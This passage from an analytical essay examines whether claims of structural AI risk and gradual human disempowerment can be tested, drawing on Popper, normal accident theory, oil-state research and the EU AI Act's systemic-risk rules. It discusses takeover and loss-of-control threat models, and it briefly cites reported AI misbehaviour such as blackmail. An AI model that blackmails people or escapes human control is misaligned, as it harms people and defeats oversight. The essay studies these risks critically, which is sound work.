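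The gap is even weaker evidence that society is losing the means to correct the problem. Young people can still vote, and governments can still pay for apprenticeships or change the tax on hiring. The gap also does not show that companies are ceasing to need people, which the theory of gradual disempowerment predicts. Employment at the firms in the ADP sample grew by about 6 per cent overall between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

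The decline could eventually reduce people's power in one way. If companies trained hardly any junior staff for fifteen years, they might have too few experienced people left to take work back from AI, even if voters or customers demanded it. To investigate this, researchers would need to know how many people can still do the work unaided and how long it takes to train more, neither of which today's employment figures measure.

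### When ordinary change is disastrous

The absorption objection also depends on the assumption that ordinary change is tolerable. Burning coal was an ordinary way to heat homes and power factories, and it helped change the climate. Oil companies added lead to petrol because it made engines run better, and the exhaust poisoned children for decades. Harm from AI could also be serious, even if it came about in much the same way as harm from earlier technologies.

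The critic can fairly reply that if AI only causes familiar harms, such as making some firms too dominant and some workers redundant, then competition law and unemployment insurance may be enough, and a new category of risk adds little. Defenders of the category need to show that AI could cause harms that these institutions would struggle to handle. They might point to the speed of the change, the difficulty of reversing it, or the loss of the power to correct it.

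Speed matters when a change outpaces the response to it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the spread of information technology brought strong growth in jobs and wages once firms and workers had adjusted. If AI required a similar adjustment in a fraction of the time, many more people could lose out before it was complete. But a fast change doesn't necessarily last. The pandemic boom in exposed jobs was large and sudden but disappeared within about two and a half years. Climate change has been much slower and is far harder to undo.

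Whether a change can be reversed is a better guide, as long as one also asks why nobody reverses it. Lambert and Schindler doubt that office work will return to its old patterns, because people value working from home. They cite an estimate that the average worker would give up about 8 per cent of their wages for the option. Remote work may therefore last because people want it. It would be more worrying if most people wanted to go back but could not, perhaps because any company that went back alone would lose its customers to competitors.

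The most important difference between AI and past technologies would be that people could lose the power to correct the harm it causes. Factory workers in the nineteenth century suffered badly from industrialisation, but factories could not run without them, so strikes were costly to the owners. Over time, workers won shorter hours and safer conditions. If AI could run the factory, a strike would achieve much less, and the same injustice might last far longer. Kulveit and colleagues fear this loss of power, which the car did not cause.

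Not every serious structural risk involves a loss of corrective power. If AI-assisted surveillance provoked a nuclear war, the result would be catastrophic even if elections and courts had worked perfectly until then. For slower harms, though, losing the power to correct them would most clearly set AI's effects apart from ordinary social change.

This loss also needs a baseline, because ordinary citizens often had little influence before AI. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions in the United States between 1981 and 2002. They concluded that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lost. Kulveit and colleagues assume that institutions today serve people fairly well, although they do not claim that these institutions are just. If that assumption is too generous, AI will be responsible for less of any future decline,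 but society will also be worse prepared to resist that decline. Researchers should therefore compare how well strikes, elections and court cases work in future with how well they worked before AI, rather than with an ideal.

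## Whether claims of structural risk can be proved wrong

Comparing strikes, elections and court cases before and after AI would be informative only if some results counted against the claim that people are losing power. Critics suspect that none would, because someone who believes in gradual disempowerment can treat falling wages as confirmation and rising wages as hiding the loss of power. If the critics are right, the claim fits every possible future and so gives no reason to expect one over another.

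### Popper and Lakatos

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed that a claim is scientific only if it is *falsifiable*, meaning that some possible observation would prove it wrong. Einstein's general theory of relativity implied that the sun's gravity bends starlight by a particular amount, so the astronomers who photographed an eclipse in 1919 could have shown that the theory was wrong. Popper contrasted this with Alfred Adler's psychology, which explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. If one man pushes a child into the water and another jumps in to save it, a follower of Adler can say that the first needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the second needed to prove he dared to attempt a rescue.

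Popper thought Marxism had gone wrong in a different way. Its early predictions about revolution were testable, but when they failed, its followers reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree again. This is an *immunising move*, a change to a claim or to how evidence is interpreted whose only effect is to protect the claim from refutation.

The structural perspective is like the advice "check the tyres first", which can be unhelpful but not false, so Popper's falsifiability criterion applies only to the specific claims people make from it. For example, suppose someone claims that competition led Uber's engineers to disable an emergency brake. Emails showing that they disabled it for an unrelated technical reason would refute the claim. The perspective becomes a problem when people fall back on it after a specific claim is refuted, and still talk as though the claim were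 true.

Claims about risk raise a further difficulty, because no single outcome contradicts a statement such as "there is a 10 per cent chance of disaster". Popper proposed that scientists agree to treat extremely improbable results as refutations. This works for a coin that someone can toss a thousand times, but it is hard to apply to humanity permanently losing control of its institutions, which can happen only once.

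Scientists also have good reasons not to abandon a theory at the first contrary observation. In the nineteenth century, Uranus did not move as Newton's theory implied. Astronomers supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, calculated where that planet should be, and in 1846 found Neptune close to that position. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from what Newton's theory implied, so astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan. Nobody found it, and Einstein's theory eventually explained the orbit without it.

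Imre Lakatos, a colleague of Popper's, built his account of science around cases like these. He judged whole research programmes instead of single claims. A programme has a hard core that its supporters refuse to give up, and other assumptions they are willing to change. It is progressive if the changes lead to new predictions and some of these come true. It is degenerating if the changes only explain away failures.

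The hard core of gradual disempowerment might be that institutions serve people largely because they need people. Suppose AI becomes able to do most office work but companies keep their staff. Supporters could explain this by saying that regulators insist on human employees. Lakatos would accept that explanation if supporters then correctly predicted that companies would dismiss staff wherever the rules were relaxed. If they instead found a new excuse for each country, the programme would be degenerating. Lakatos gave no rule for how long to wait before abandoning a degenerating programme, so his standard helps to compare theories but can't determine when to give one up.

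### Why structural claims are hard to refute

Kulveit and colleagues do not say when people will lose control. If people still direct their governments in 2040, a supporter can say they will lose control by 2060. A prediction that something will happen eventually can come true, but it can never be proved wrong, because there is always more time.

Adding a date makes such claims only somewhat easier to test. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 forecast by Andrew Critch, who gave a 40 per cent chance that humanity would cede control of the Earth to AI during the 2030s in a way that led to extinction, with the last people dying in the 2040s. If a sceptic puts the chance at 1 per cent and people are still alive in 2050, that outcome will have been 60 per cent likely on Critch's estimate and 99 per cent likely on the sceptic's. This would favour the sceptic, but by a factor of less than two.

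Participants in an online discussion of AI risk tried to settle a similar disagreement with a bet. One of them pointed out that money would be worthless to the winner after a catastrophe, so he suggested that the sceptic pay $1,000 now and receive $2,000, adjusted for interest, in 2035 if the world was still much the same. They had not agreed on terms, but negotiating a bet makes both people say what they expect and by when.

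A second difficulty is that the theory describes tendencies without giving magnitudes. Institutions "might drift" away from what people want as they come to rely less on human work, but Kulveit and colleagues do not say how much less, or how far the institutions would drift. They leave it to future research to find the thresholds beyond which human influence becomes critically compromised. Until someone finds them, a supporter can explain any lack of decline in human influence by saying that society has not reached them.

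Good news is the hardest evidence to use against claims of structural risk, because it can be consistent with them. Kulveit and colleagues expect that people could lose influence during a period of strong growth and "apparent prosperity", which might hide the loss. Government might also look better, with less crime, less petty corruption and more efficient services. They expect that human culture could flourish while it became marginal. They compare this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before, although their cultures have little influence within modern states.

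Claiming that good news hides a problem is not in itself an immunising move. Booms do sometimes hide problems, and a theory may predict misleading good news as long as it also predicts something that would expose the problem. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate their argument with a simplified model in which wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks and collapse before it takes over the last ones. Rising wages today are consistent with the model, but the model would be wrong if wages were still rising when AI could do nearly everything. A supporter who then claimed that the rising wages were still hiding the problem would be making an immunising move.

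A warning can also prevent what it predicts. Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that people respond to how they interpret a technology as well as to what it does. He gives the example of a healthy bank that fails because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Conversely, if a warning about AI persuades people to strengthen unions and courts, the decline it predicted may never come, and it will be hard to tell whether the warning was mistaken or successful.

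Jedlička complains that gradual scenarios contain feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process down. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether states, markets and culture could keep each other in check, but argue that using one to restrain another may backfire. For example, a government that gives everyone an income to replace lost wages also gains power over them. Jedlička is right that resistance and conflict deserve more attention than Kulveit and colleagues give them. But his own alternative is even harder to refute, because he expects that the future may branch, reverse or change abruptly, and most possible futures would fit that description. His most testable claim is that AI's spread is likely to provoke serious social conflict. He would be wrong about this if AI took over most work with little organised opposition.

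### The precedent of normal accident theory

Social scientists and engineers have argued about a similar theory for decades. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who advised the presidential commission on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are bound to have accidents however careful their operators are. These systems have two properties. One is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can easily see. The other is tight coupling, which means that there is so little slack between the parts that a fault spreads before anyone can understand it. Like claims of structural risk, Perrow's theory attributes harm to how a system is arranged instead of to one incompetent person.

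Hopkins's *The limits of normal accident theory* objected that the theory's concepts were too poorly defined to establish what it covered, that it applied to very few accidents and that it was of little use to policymakers. According to Sammarco's *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, Hopkins's 1999 criticism also included the lack of criteria for measuring complexity and coupling. Without such criteria, an analyst can decide how tightly coupled a system is after learning how often it fails, and the theory will then seem to fit.

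In a footnote quoted in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009), Perrow admitted that he had possibly inferred coupling and complexity from a rough idea of how often each kind of system had accidents. He recommended testing his theory with better-defined concepts and on systems he had not examined.

Perrow's theory appears to fail if one accepts his classification. Leveson and colleagues observe that he put nuclear weapons and aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and commercial flying is very safe. He put manufacturing in the opposite group, although it includes oil refineries and chemical plants, which have high accident rates. They think that complexity does make accidents more likely, and that Perrow's mistake was to treat all the systems in an industry as if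 they had the same design.

A school opposed to Perrow's held that some organisations, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, avoid disaster through expertise and constant attention to small problems. Both sides could also read the same record in their own favour. Leveson and colleagues ask whether a plane crash supports Perrow, or whether the long decline in crashes supports his rivals. Scott Sagan's history of near-misses with nuclear weapons could likewise show that we were lucky or that the safeguards worked.

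*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that the rival school's examples support Perrow's theory. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart, so one controller's mistake does not immediately endanger other planes. The system is therefore loosely coupled, and Perrow would expect it to be safe. Reclassifying this counterexample as a confirmation is legitimate because anyone can check the sectors and distances without knowing the accident rate. Inferring loose coupling from the absence of accidents would have been circular and would have shielded the theory from refutation.

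Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, conclude that it does not appear to be. A long record of safe operation cannot disprove it, because an accident could still happen tomorrow. Analysts can also choose the boundaries of the system so that a normal accident either did or did not occur. Claims of gradual disempowerment would have the same boundary problem. If people lost their influence over employers but kept it over governments, whether they had lost power would depend on which institutions one counted.

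Silvast and Kelman still want engineers to learn the theory because, even if it is a truism, society does not act as though it were true. That is a reasonable defence of the theory as a perspective, but it does not help someone who has to estimate how likely an accident is.

The best reply to Hopkins came from people who found ways to measure what Perrow had described. *Normal Accidents* had prompted very few tests before *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) reported one. Sammarco summarises research by Frederick Wolf, who drew refineries as networks of pipes and processing units and estimated how many states each refinery could be in. Wolf found that the complex, tightly coupled refineries had more fires, explosions and accidental releases of hazardous material. In *Normal accident theory validated* (2002), he studied 70 American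 refineries between 1993 and 1997 and found a statistically significant relationship between their reliability and the resources available to them, which he associates with coupling.

This measure of complexity works only for refineries, so Sammarco developed others for computer systems. He had 32 people operate a simpler and a more complex version of a simulated lighting system, and they found the complex version less predictable and harder to use. Five of his 15 measures correlated with these judgements. A lighting simulator is much simpler than a nuclear plant, but the experiment shows that a vague concept can be made measurable.

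Wolf tested whether more complex refineries have more accidents. He did not test whether accidents are inevitable, which no five-year study could do. The comparison is also more useful, because an engineer can use it to choose between two designs. People who worry about structural risk could likewise replace predictions about what will eventually happen with comparisons. It is almost impossible to refute the claim that institutions that do not need people will eventually fail them, but researchers can already investigate whether governments that depend less on their citizens do less for them.

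### The charge against Yudkowsky and Soares

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), the best-known recent accusation of unfalsifiability in AI safety, criticises the theory in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, not claims of structural risk. In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI systems trained with methods like today's will have preferences alien to ours, and will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. The three critics founded Mechanize, an AI company, and begin by saying that people accuse them of work that will destroy the world.

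Barnett and colleagues do not require anyone to have observed a hostile superintelligence, but they want a theory that predicts one to make predictions about existing systems too. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if its only predictions are about future superintelligent AI. They also object that whenever new evidence seemed to challenge Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, the pair said it had been compatible with that evidence all along.

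Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to an AI system's friendly behaviour, because companies train their chatbots to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could dismiss anybody's kindness this way. A colleague who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but we do not take that idea seriously without specific evidence. The comparison leaves out the training. If the colleague's boss had ordered him to bring the cookies, we would learn much less from them about his generosity.

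Barnett and colleagues also argue in the essay that the misbehaviour cited in the book, including blackmail and antisemitic outbursts, is typically human and therefore counts against alien motives. This is in tension with their claim that the theory can't be tested, because if such evidence counts against the theory, it is testable. Their complaint would then be that the theory's supporters won't accept the results, which is a criticism of the supporters rather than the theory.

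Two parts of this criticism also apply to gradual disempowerment. Its supporters should say what they expect to see before the catastrophe, and they discount prosperity as evidence of safety, just as others discount a chatbot's friendliness. The complaint about hidden motives does not apply, because the theory does not depend on them. Its predictions concern governments, companies and cultures, and historians have centuries of records of how these treat people.

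The two theories also differ over when people could discover a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares think that engineers will have only one chance to align a superintelligence. Barnett and colleagues answer that AI will pass through many intermediate stages, in which people can notice problems and correct them, as they did with cars and planes. Gradual disempowerment would take place during such stages, so researchers should be able to observe it, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt whether people who observed it would still have the power to stop it.

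### Arguments from logic

One commenter on the essay replied that many arguments about AI risk are "necessarily logical rather than empirical". The commenter argued that the feared behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, so it is silly to reject an argument about the future because nobody has seen the behaviour yet. The commenter added that when researchers produce such behaviour in an experiment, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial.

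The reply is partly right. If a bridge can bear 30 tonnes and a 40-tonne lorry is about to cross, closing the bridge is justified even though it hasn't collapsed. But that conclusion depends on the 30-tonne limit, which engineers found by testing steel. If they got it wrong, the bridge may be safe. The gradual disempowerment argument likewise depends on premises about how institutions behave, which logic alone can't establish.

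Others in the discussion disagreed about whether one may defend an argument by changing its premises after they come under attack. One participant thought the case for doom did not require alien preferences, since an AI system with any goals that left out what people collectively want could be disastrous. Another answered that this might be a better argument, but it was no longer the one Yudkowsky and Soares had made. Hopkins had the same objection to some attempts to extend normal accident theory, which he thought replaced the theory.

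Changing an argument is fine as long as nobody assumes the old conclusions still follow. Tom Davidson, for instance, argues that aligned AI would leave some people in power. A supporter of the gradual disempowerment argument could respond that it means most people losing power to a few. That is probably more likely than all of humanity losing power, but it is a different claim and calls for different precautions.

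### Whether Kulveit's reply to critics is fair

In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Jan Kulveit describes conversations with intelligent, well-informed critics who seem to avoid the main argument. In the shell game, a critic who hears that AI could turn the economy against people replies that the government will redistribute the money. When asked what will keep the government on people's side, the critic appeals to some other part of society, again moving the hard part of the problem elsewhere. In a flinch, the critic follows the argument and then turns away from its conclusion.

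Accusing a critic of playing a shell game is legitimate, since anyone can check whether the critic's answers are circular. But the accusation doesn't fit every critic. Davidson openly defends the difficult part of his view, that money, culture and political power can protect one another, though he may be wrong about it.

The idea of flinching is riskier. Popper complained that Marxists blamed disagreement on class interest and psychoanalysts blamed it on repression, so that rejecting either theory only confirmed it. Kulveit's supporters would be protecting their theory from criticism in the same way if they used flinching as a reason not to answer an objection. Kulveit himself answered Davidson's objections at length, so accusing him of this would be unfair. In any case, the psychology of the people arguing is poor evidence about institutions, and a critic could just as easily attribute belief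 in the risk to enjoyment of stories about the end of the world.

### What would count against each premise

Kulveit and colleagues set out their argument as six numbered claims. They do not say what would refute each one, but one can work out reasonable candidates.

| Claim | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| 1. Large systems such as governments and economies broadly give people what they want, but not automatically | Most outcomes already go against what people want, or institutions serve people well without any pressure to do so |
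| 2. People keep these systems in line through deliberate acts such as voting, and because the systems need human labour and thought | Institutions treat people who neither work nor vote as well as they treat those who do |
| 3. If the systems need people less, people will have less influence over them, and the systems may serve them worse | Governments or companies that come to need people much less go on serving them equally well for decades |
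| 4. Where the systems already reward harmful outcomes, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively | Organisations that hand decisions to AI cause no more of these harms than similar organisations that do not |
| 5. The systems affect each other, so a failure in one can make the others worse | When people lose influence in one system, they usually use another to get it back |
| 6. If the systems go on drifting away from people, humanity will probably lose its power, which would be an existential catastrophe | People who have lost most of their influence over several systems, and whose work is no longer needed, regularly recover it |

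For the first claim, Kulveit and colleagues describe today's systems as "fairly aligned" with human preferences in the main text, but commit only to "some degree of alignment" in a footnote. The weaker version is nearly impossible to refute, because even a cruel dictatorship usually satisfies some preferences, if only by keeping most of its people fed. It also supports a weaker conclusion, because people have less to lose if institutions already serve them badly.

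The second claim is hard to test while every society still relies on people, but partial tests exist. Many rich countries spend a great deal on pensioners, who no longer work, although pensioners vote and workers expect to grow old. Young children and people with severe disabilities would be a better test, though many of them have relatives who work and vote.

An example that Kulveit and colleagues use for the fifth claim can also count against it. As they say, the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence governments and public attitudes. But many governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and banned smoking in public places, so people did use one system to correct another. To judge the claim, researchers would need to study many such cases and measure how often correction came and how long it took.

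The sixth claim is the hardest to test. Workers and women won rights while the economy needed their work, so these cases do not show what would happen without that need. The final catastrophe would be direct evidence, but it would come too late to be useful.

The argument could survive without the fourth and fifth claims, which explain why the process might be faster or harder to stop, but it needs the other four. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first is 80 per cent likely to be true, and that each of the other three is 80 per cent likely if those before it are true. The chance that all four are true is then about 41 per cent. Critics can therefore doubt the conclusion without refuting any single claim, and supporters gain most from evidence about the weakest one.

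### Oil states as a test of the third premise

Some governments already get most of their money from sources other than their citizens' work. Economists call these *rentier states*, and most depend on oil. Kulveit and colleagues use them to illustrate what might happen if most tax revenue came from AI, since a government with oil money can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite instead of listening to taxpayers. If the third premise is right, rentier states should be less accountable to their citizens than governments that rely on taxes.

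Michael Ross tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for differences such as income. Ross found some support for three explanations. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and spending high, which reduces the demand for representation. They can also pay for larger security forces. Finally, oil can make a country rich without moving its people into the industrial and service jobs that often accompany demands for democracy.

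Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that comparisons between countries can mislead, because countries such as Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil. They followed individual countries over time, with data going back to 1800, and asked whether each became less democratic as it came to rely more on oil and minerals. They found no such effect in the long run, and some signs of the opposite.

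Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the effect of oil had changed. Foreign companies kept much of the profit until the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil industries. When they reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and allowed for this change, Andersen and Ross found that oil had made a transition to democracy less likely in the later period.

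Their reply limits the theory to the years in which it works, which could look like an immunising move. But the theory was always about money that reaches the government, so there was a reason to expect a change when governments began to receive more of it. The revision also makes a new prediction, that oil should do less harm to democracy where private companies own it and keep most of the profit. By Lakatos's standard, the revision is progressive if evidence from such countries supports this prediction.

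*The Political Resource Curse* (2014), by David Wiens, Paul Poast and William Roberts Clark, found that between 1816 and 2006, autocracies that depended more on natural resources were less likely to become democratic, but dependence had no appreciable effect on whether existing democracies survived. Norway, for example, was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. A later study of government revenue by Wilson Prichard, Paola Salardi and Paul Segal (2018) again found a link between reliance on non-tax income and weaker democracy.

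This evidence moderately supports the third premise for autocracies, but it gives much less reason to expect that established democracies will collapse when they stop needing their citizens' taxes. People in democracies might still lose influence even if elections continue. These studies would not detect that loss if they recorded only the form of government.

Oil is also an imperfect analogy for AI. Oil states still need human soldiers, police and officials, any of whom can refuse an order. AI might replace them too, in which case the oil evidence understates the danger. But a government can own an oilfield, while income from AI might come through private companies with power of their own. Some of the danger to citizens could then shift from the government to those companies.

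### How far evidence should change a belief

Most evidence about structural risk neither proves nor refutes a claim, so it is more useful to ask how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Statisticians call this comparison a *likelihood ratio*.

The structural hypothesis is that AI is causing people to lose their power over institutions. The ordinary hypothesis is that AI is changing society much as earlier technologies did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives the structural hypothesis a 20 per cent chance and the ordinary hypothesis 80 per cent. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, the structural hypothesis would be true in 200 and the ordinary hypothesis in 800.

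Now suppose that young people find fewer jobs in occupations exposed to AI. This has a probability of 0.8 under the structural hypothesis and 0.7 under the ordinary one. It happens in 160 of the 200 structural worlds and 560 of the 800 ordinary worlds. Of the 720 worlds in which it happens, 160 are structural, so the person's belief should rise only from 20 to 22 per cent. The rise is small because the outcome is almost as likely under the ordinary hypothesis.

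Eleven independent pieces of evidence of this strength would raise the belief above 50 per cent, but news stories about the same fall in hiring are not independent, so eleven of them would not be enough.

A government might instead come to get most of its money from AI companies and still expand its citizens' rights over the next ten years. If this has a probability of 0.2 under the structural hypothesis and 0.7 under the ordinary one, it happens in 40 structural worlds and 560 ordinary ones, so belief in the structural hypothesis should fall to about 7 per cent. A test that can seriously weaken a theory can also strongly support it. If the government did not expand those rights, which happens in 160 structural worlds and 240 ordinary ones, the belief should rise to 40 per cent.

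The same arithmetic applies to prosperity that might be hiding a decline. Suppose that prosperity has a probability of 0.7 under the structural hypothesis and 0.9 under the ordinary one. Seeing prosperity should then lower belief in the structural hypothesis from 20 to about 16 per cent, while visible decline should raise it to about 43 per cent. A supporter can fairly say that prosperity is only weak evidence against the theory. But nobody can consistently treat both prosperity and decline as evidence for it, because if decline would raise a person's belief, its absence has to lower it at least a little.

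The calculation is only as reliable as the probabilities used in it, and people who already know what happened can choose probabilities that support their view. So supporters and critics would have to write theirs down in advance. They might still disagree, but each would have said which results would change their mind, and by how much.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest many measures, including AI's share of national output, the proportion of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and the amount of popular culture that AI produces. All of these would probably rise under the ordinary hypothesis too, so they resemble the evidence that moved the belief by two points. They also suggest measuring how well traditional democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. If laws continued to change when most voters wanted them to, even in countries where a large share of tax revenue came from AI, that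 would count against the theory.

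## Whether the category is too broad to guide policy

A claim can be testable and still not help a government decide what to do. Suppose researchers found that laws followed voters' wishes less closely in countries where AI companies paid most of the taxes. A minister who accepted this would still have to decide whether to change the tax system, the lobbying rules or the companies themselves. Critics think structural risk always leaves officials in this position, because the category covers so much and makes nobody in particular responsible.

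### What a regulator needs

Regulators can act on a risk only if there is a threshold between acceptable and unacceptable, an indicator that shows when someone has crossed it, a body with the power to respond, and a remedy. Lead in drinking water has all four. The law sets a maximum concentration, laboratories measure the lead level, a water company or public authority has to respond, and the remedy is to replace the pipes.

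Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave a similar list of what collective rules for AI would require. People would have to share a definition of the problem, agree where to draw lines, have the technical means to monitor them, and be able to punish anyone who crossed them. They warned that even this would not guarantee success. They emphasised punishment, which is especially difficult between countries. Within a country, it can be just as hard to decide who should act, since a problem that involves employment, taxation and the media may be split among three ministries or assigned to none.

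Structural risk as a whole meets none of the four requirements. Nobody can say how much of it is too much, and no single agency or remedy could deal with monopolies, surveillance and nuclear war. Health ministries likewise have no threshold or cure for disease in general, but they manage well enough with measles vaccines and limits on lead. A fairer test is whether particular structural risks meet the requirements.

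| Risk | Threshold | Indicator | Responsible body | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies shorten safety tests to keep up with rivals | A minimum testing period | Days spent on testing | An AI regulator | Delay the release |
| A government needs its citizens less because AI companies pay most of its taxes | None agreed | Share of revenue from AI companies | The same government | Stronger constitutional rights, perhaps |
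| AI helps states find each other's nuclear weapons | None agreed | Mostly secret | None above the states | An arms-control agreement |

The first risk meets all four requirements. The second has a good indicator, but the government that would have to act is the one whose incentives have changed. The third involves two nuclear states, and no authority can impose a solution on them. All three descriptions are specific, so breadth does not explain why the second and third are so difficult. A narrower definition of structural risk would neither give the government a reason to limit its own power nor create an authority over the two states.

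### How the EU defined systemic risk

European lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act when OpenAI released ChatGPT. They had planned to regulate AI systems mainly by their use, for example in medical devices or recruitment. A model that people can use for almost anything did not fit this plan, so they added a category of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". This category shows how a law can handle broad harms to society, although systemic risk is not a synonym for structural risk.

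Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights "or the society as a whole". The effects must also be able to spread widely through the value chain, which includes the companies that build products on a model.

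The phrase "society as a whole" excludes almost nothing. The EU AI Act's *Recital 110*, which explains the category, mentions major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and the spread of false content, and says that the list is incomplete.

The first condition is much narrower. If companies could replace translators with a model released five years ago, the job losses would not be specific to the most advanced capabilities, no matter how many there were. Effects that meet the condition now may also stop meeting it later. A capability that only the best models have today may be common in three years, and its effects could then fall outside the definition even if they had become worse.

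Many structural risks don't fit this definition. For example, competition that leads companies to cut their testing is not a capability of any model. If it makes models more dangerous, the definition may cover that danger, but not the competition itself.

A regulator can apply the EU AI Act without first measuring harm to society. Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic steps of arithmetic. This threshold identifies models that deserve attention, but it does not show which harms they might cause or how likely those harms are.

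In *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025), Samuel Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, criticises this arrangement, arguing that "systemic risk" stands in for lawmakers' uncertainty about what these models will do. A model below the computing threshold could be dangerous if somebody built it into critical infrastructure, while a model above the threshold might pose no systemic risk. The definition of high-impact capabilities is also circular in practice, since regulators have to compare each new model with what the best models can already do.

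Carey contrasts the AI Act's use of "systemic risk" with its use in finance, where the term covers failures within the financial system, like those of 2008. The Act also covers effects on the society around the models, which are more speculative and much harder to list. Carey cites a taxonomy of systemic risks by Uuk and colleagues, which has thirteen main entries and fifty contributing factors. A regulator could use a list of that length to check for gaps, but would need another way to decide what to do first.

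Carey's worry about who fills this gap in the law is more serious. The law doesn't settle which risks count or how to reduce them, so much of this is decided in a code of practice that AI companies help to write, and then in the companies' own assessments. The companies have the necessary expertise, but Carey expects them to favour risks they can measure and model technically.

A more precise law is not necessarily better. Carey repeats an example from the sociologists of law Michael King and Chris Thornhill about European rules on the mesh size of fishing nets, which let small fish escape so that stocks could recover. Experts later questioned whether boats should be catching the large fish, which were the most likely to produce large offspring. The rule had a clear threshold and indicator, since anyone could measure a net, but it may have protected the wrong fish. Carey uses the example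 to show that law depends on unsettled science. It is also a reason to keep a broad purpose in the law and put the precise measures in rules that officials can revise more easily.

### The four risks in the Code of Practice

The EU took roughly this approach in 2025, when it published a code of practice that companies can voluntarily follow to meet their duties under the Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to models with systemic risk, and it narrows the category to four risks that companies must always assess:

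- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents.
- Loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- Harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

An appendix gives examples of other harms to society, including harm to privacy, mental health, the environment, economic security and democratic processes, as well as concentration of power. Companies must draw on these examples when they list possible risks, and each company then decides which risks on its list are systemic risks of its own model. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies must always assess the four but are also expected to identify others.

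The standards differ after that. For each of the four risks, a company has to define measurable levels of danger based on what the model can do, including at least one level the model has not reached. For any other risk, it may use different criteria if measurable levels are unsuitable. A company that identified a risk to democracy would still have to analyse it and justify calling it acceptable, but would have far more freedom to decide what "acceptable" meant.

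Carey objected that a draft of the code had demoted fundamental rights to a list of risks that companies might consider. The final text is somewhat stronger, because it requires companies to consider fundamental rights when they look for risks. But none of the four compulsory risks is mainly about privacy or discrimination, so his objection still partly holds.

Gradual disempowerment is even harder to classify. The code defines loss of control as people being unable to direct or shut down a model. In Kulveit and colleagues' theory, people might lose power even if they could shut down every model, because any company or country that shut its models down would fall behind. Concentration of power is a closer match, but it leaves out the possibility that nobody ends up in charge.

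The code also lists features that help to make a risk systemic. Two of them, that harm can arrive quickly and that a few actors or events can trigger it, describe a cyberattack better than a slow change caused by millions of separate decisions. A third, that the harm is difficult or impossible to reverse, does fit gradual disempowerment. A risk needn't have all these features, so a company could include slow structural harms, but it would have little guidance on how to assess them.

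Each company assesses its own model. Suppose twenty models each replaced 1 per cent of a country's office workers. Every company might reasonably conclude that its model's effect was acceptable, even though the models together had replaced a fifth of the workers. The code tells companies to consider how their models interact with other models, but a company that found a problem could withdraw only its own.

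One part of the code deals very well with a structural cause. It says that testers should have adequate time, and that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and testing methods. If companies are shortening their tests because their competitors do, they need a common minimum. Under the code, the EU's AI Office also receives a report on each model, and companies that follow the code agree not to proceed until they have judged the risks acceptable. The code includes this testing guidance without listing competition between developers as a source of systemic risk. The main weakness is that the 20 days are only guidance in a voluntary code, so a company that expected its rivals to ignore them would still be tempted to hurry.

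The independent experts who led the drafting defended a narrow reading of the law. In their view, the core of the definition is that a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and they wrote the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might exceed the computing threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update it. They also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. Even a unit that size could not investigate every way AI affects society, which was a good practical reason to concentrate on a few dangers. But harms that no single model causes then receive the least attention, even though companies have the least reason to look for those harms on their own.

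### A court's objection to a systemic-risk decision

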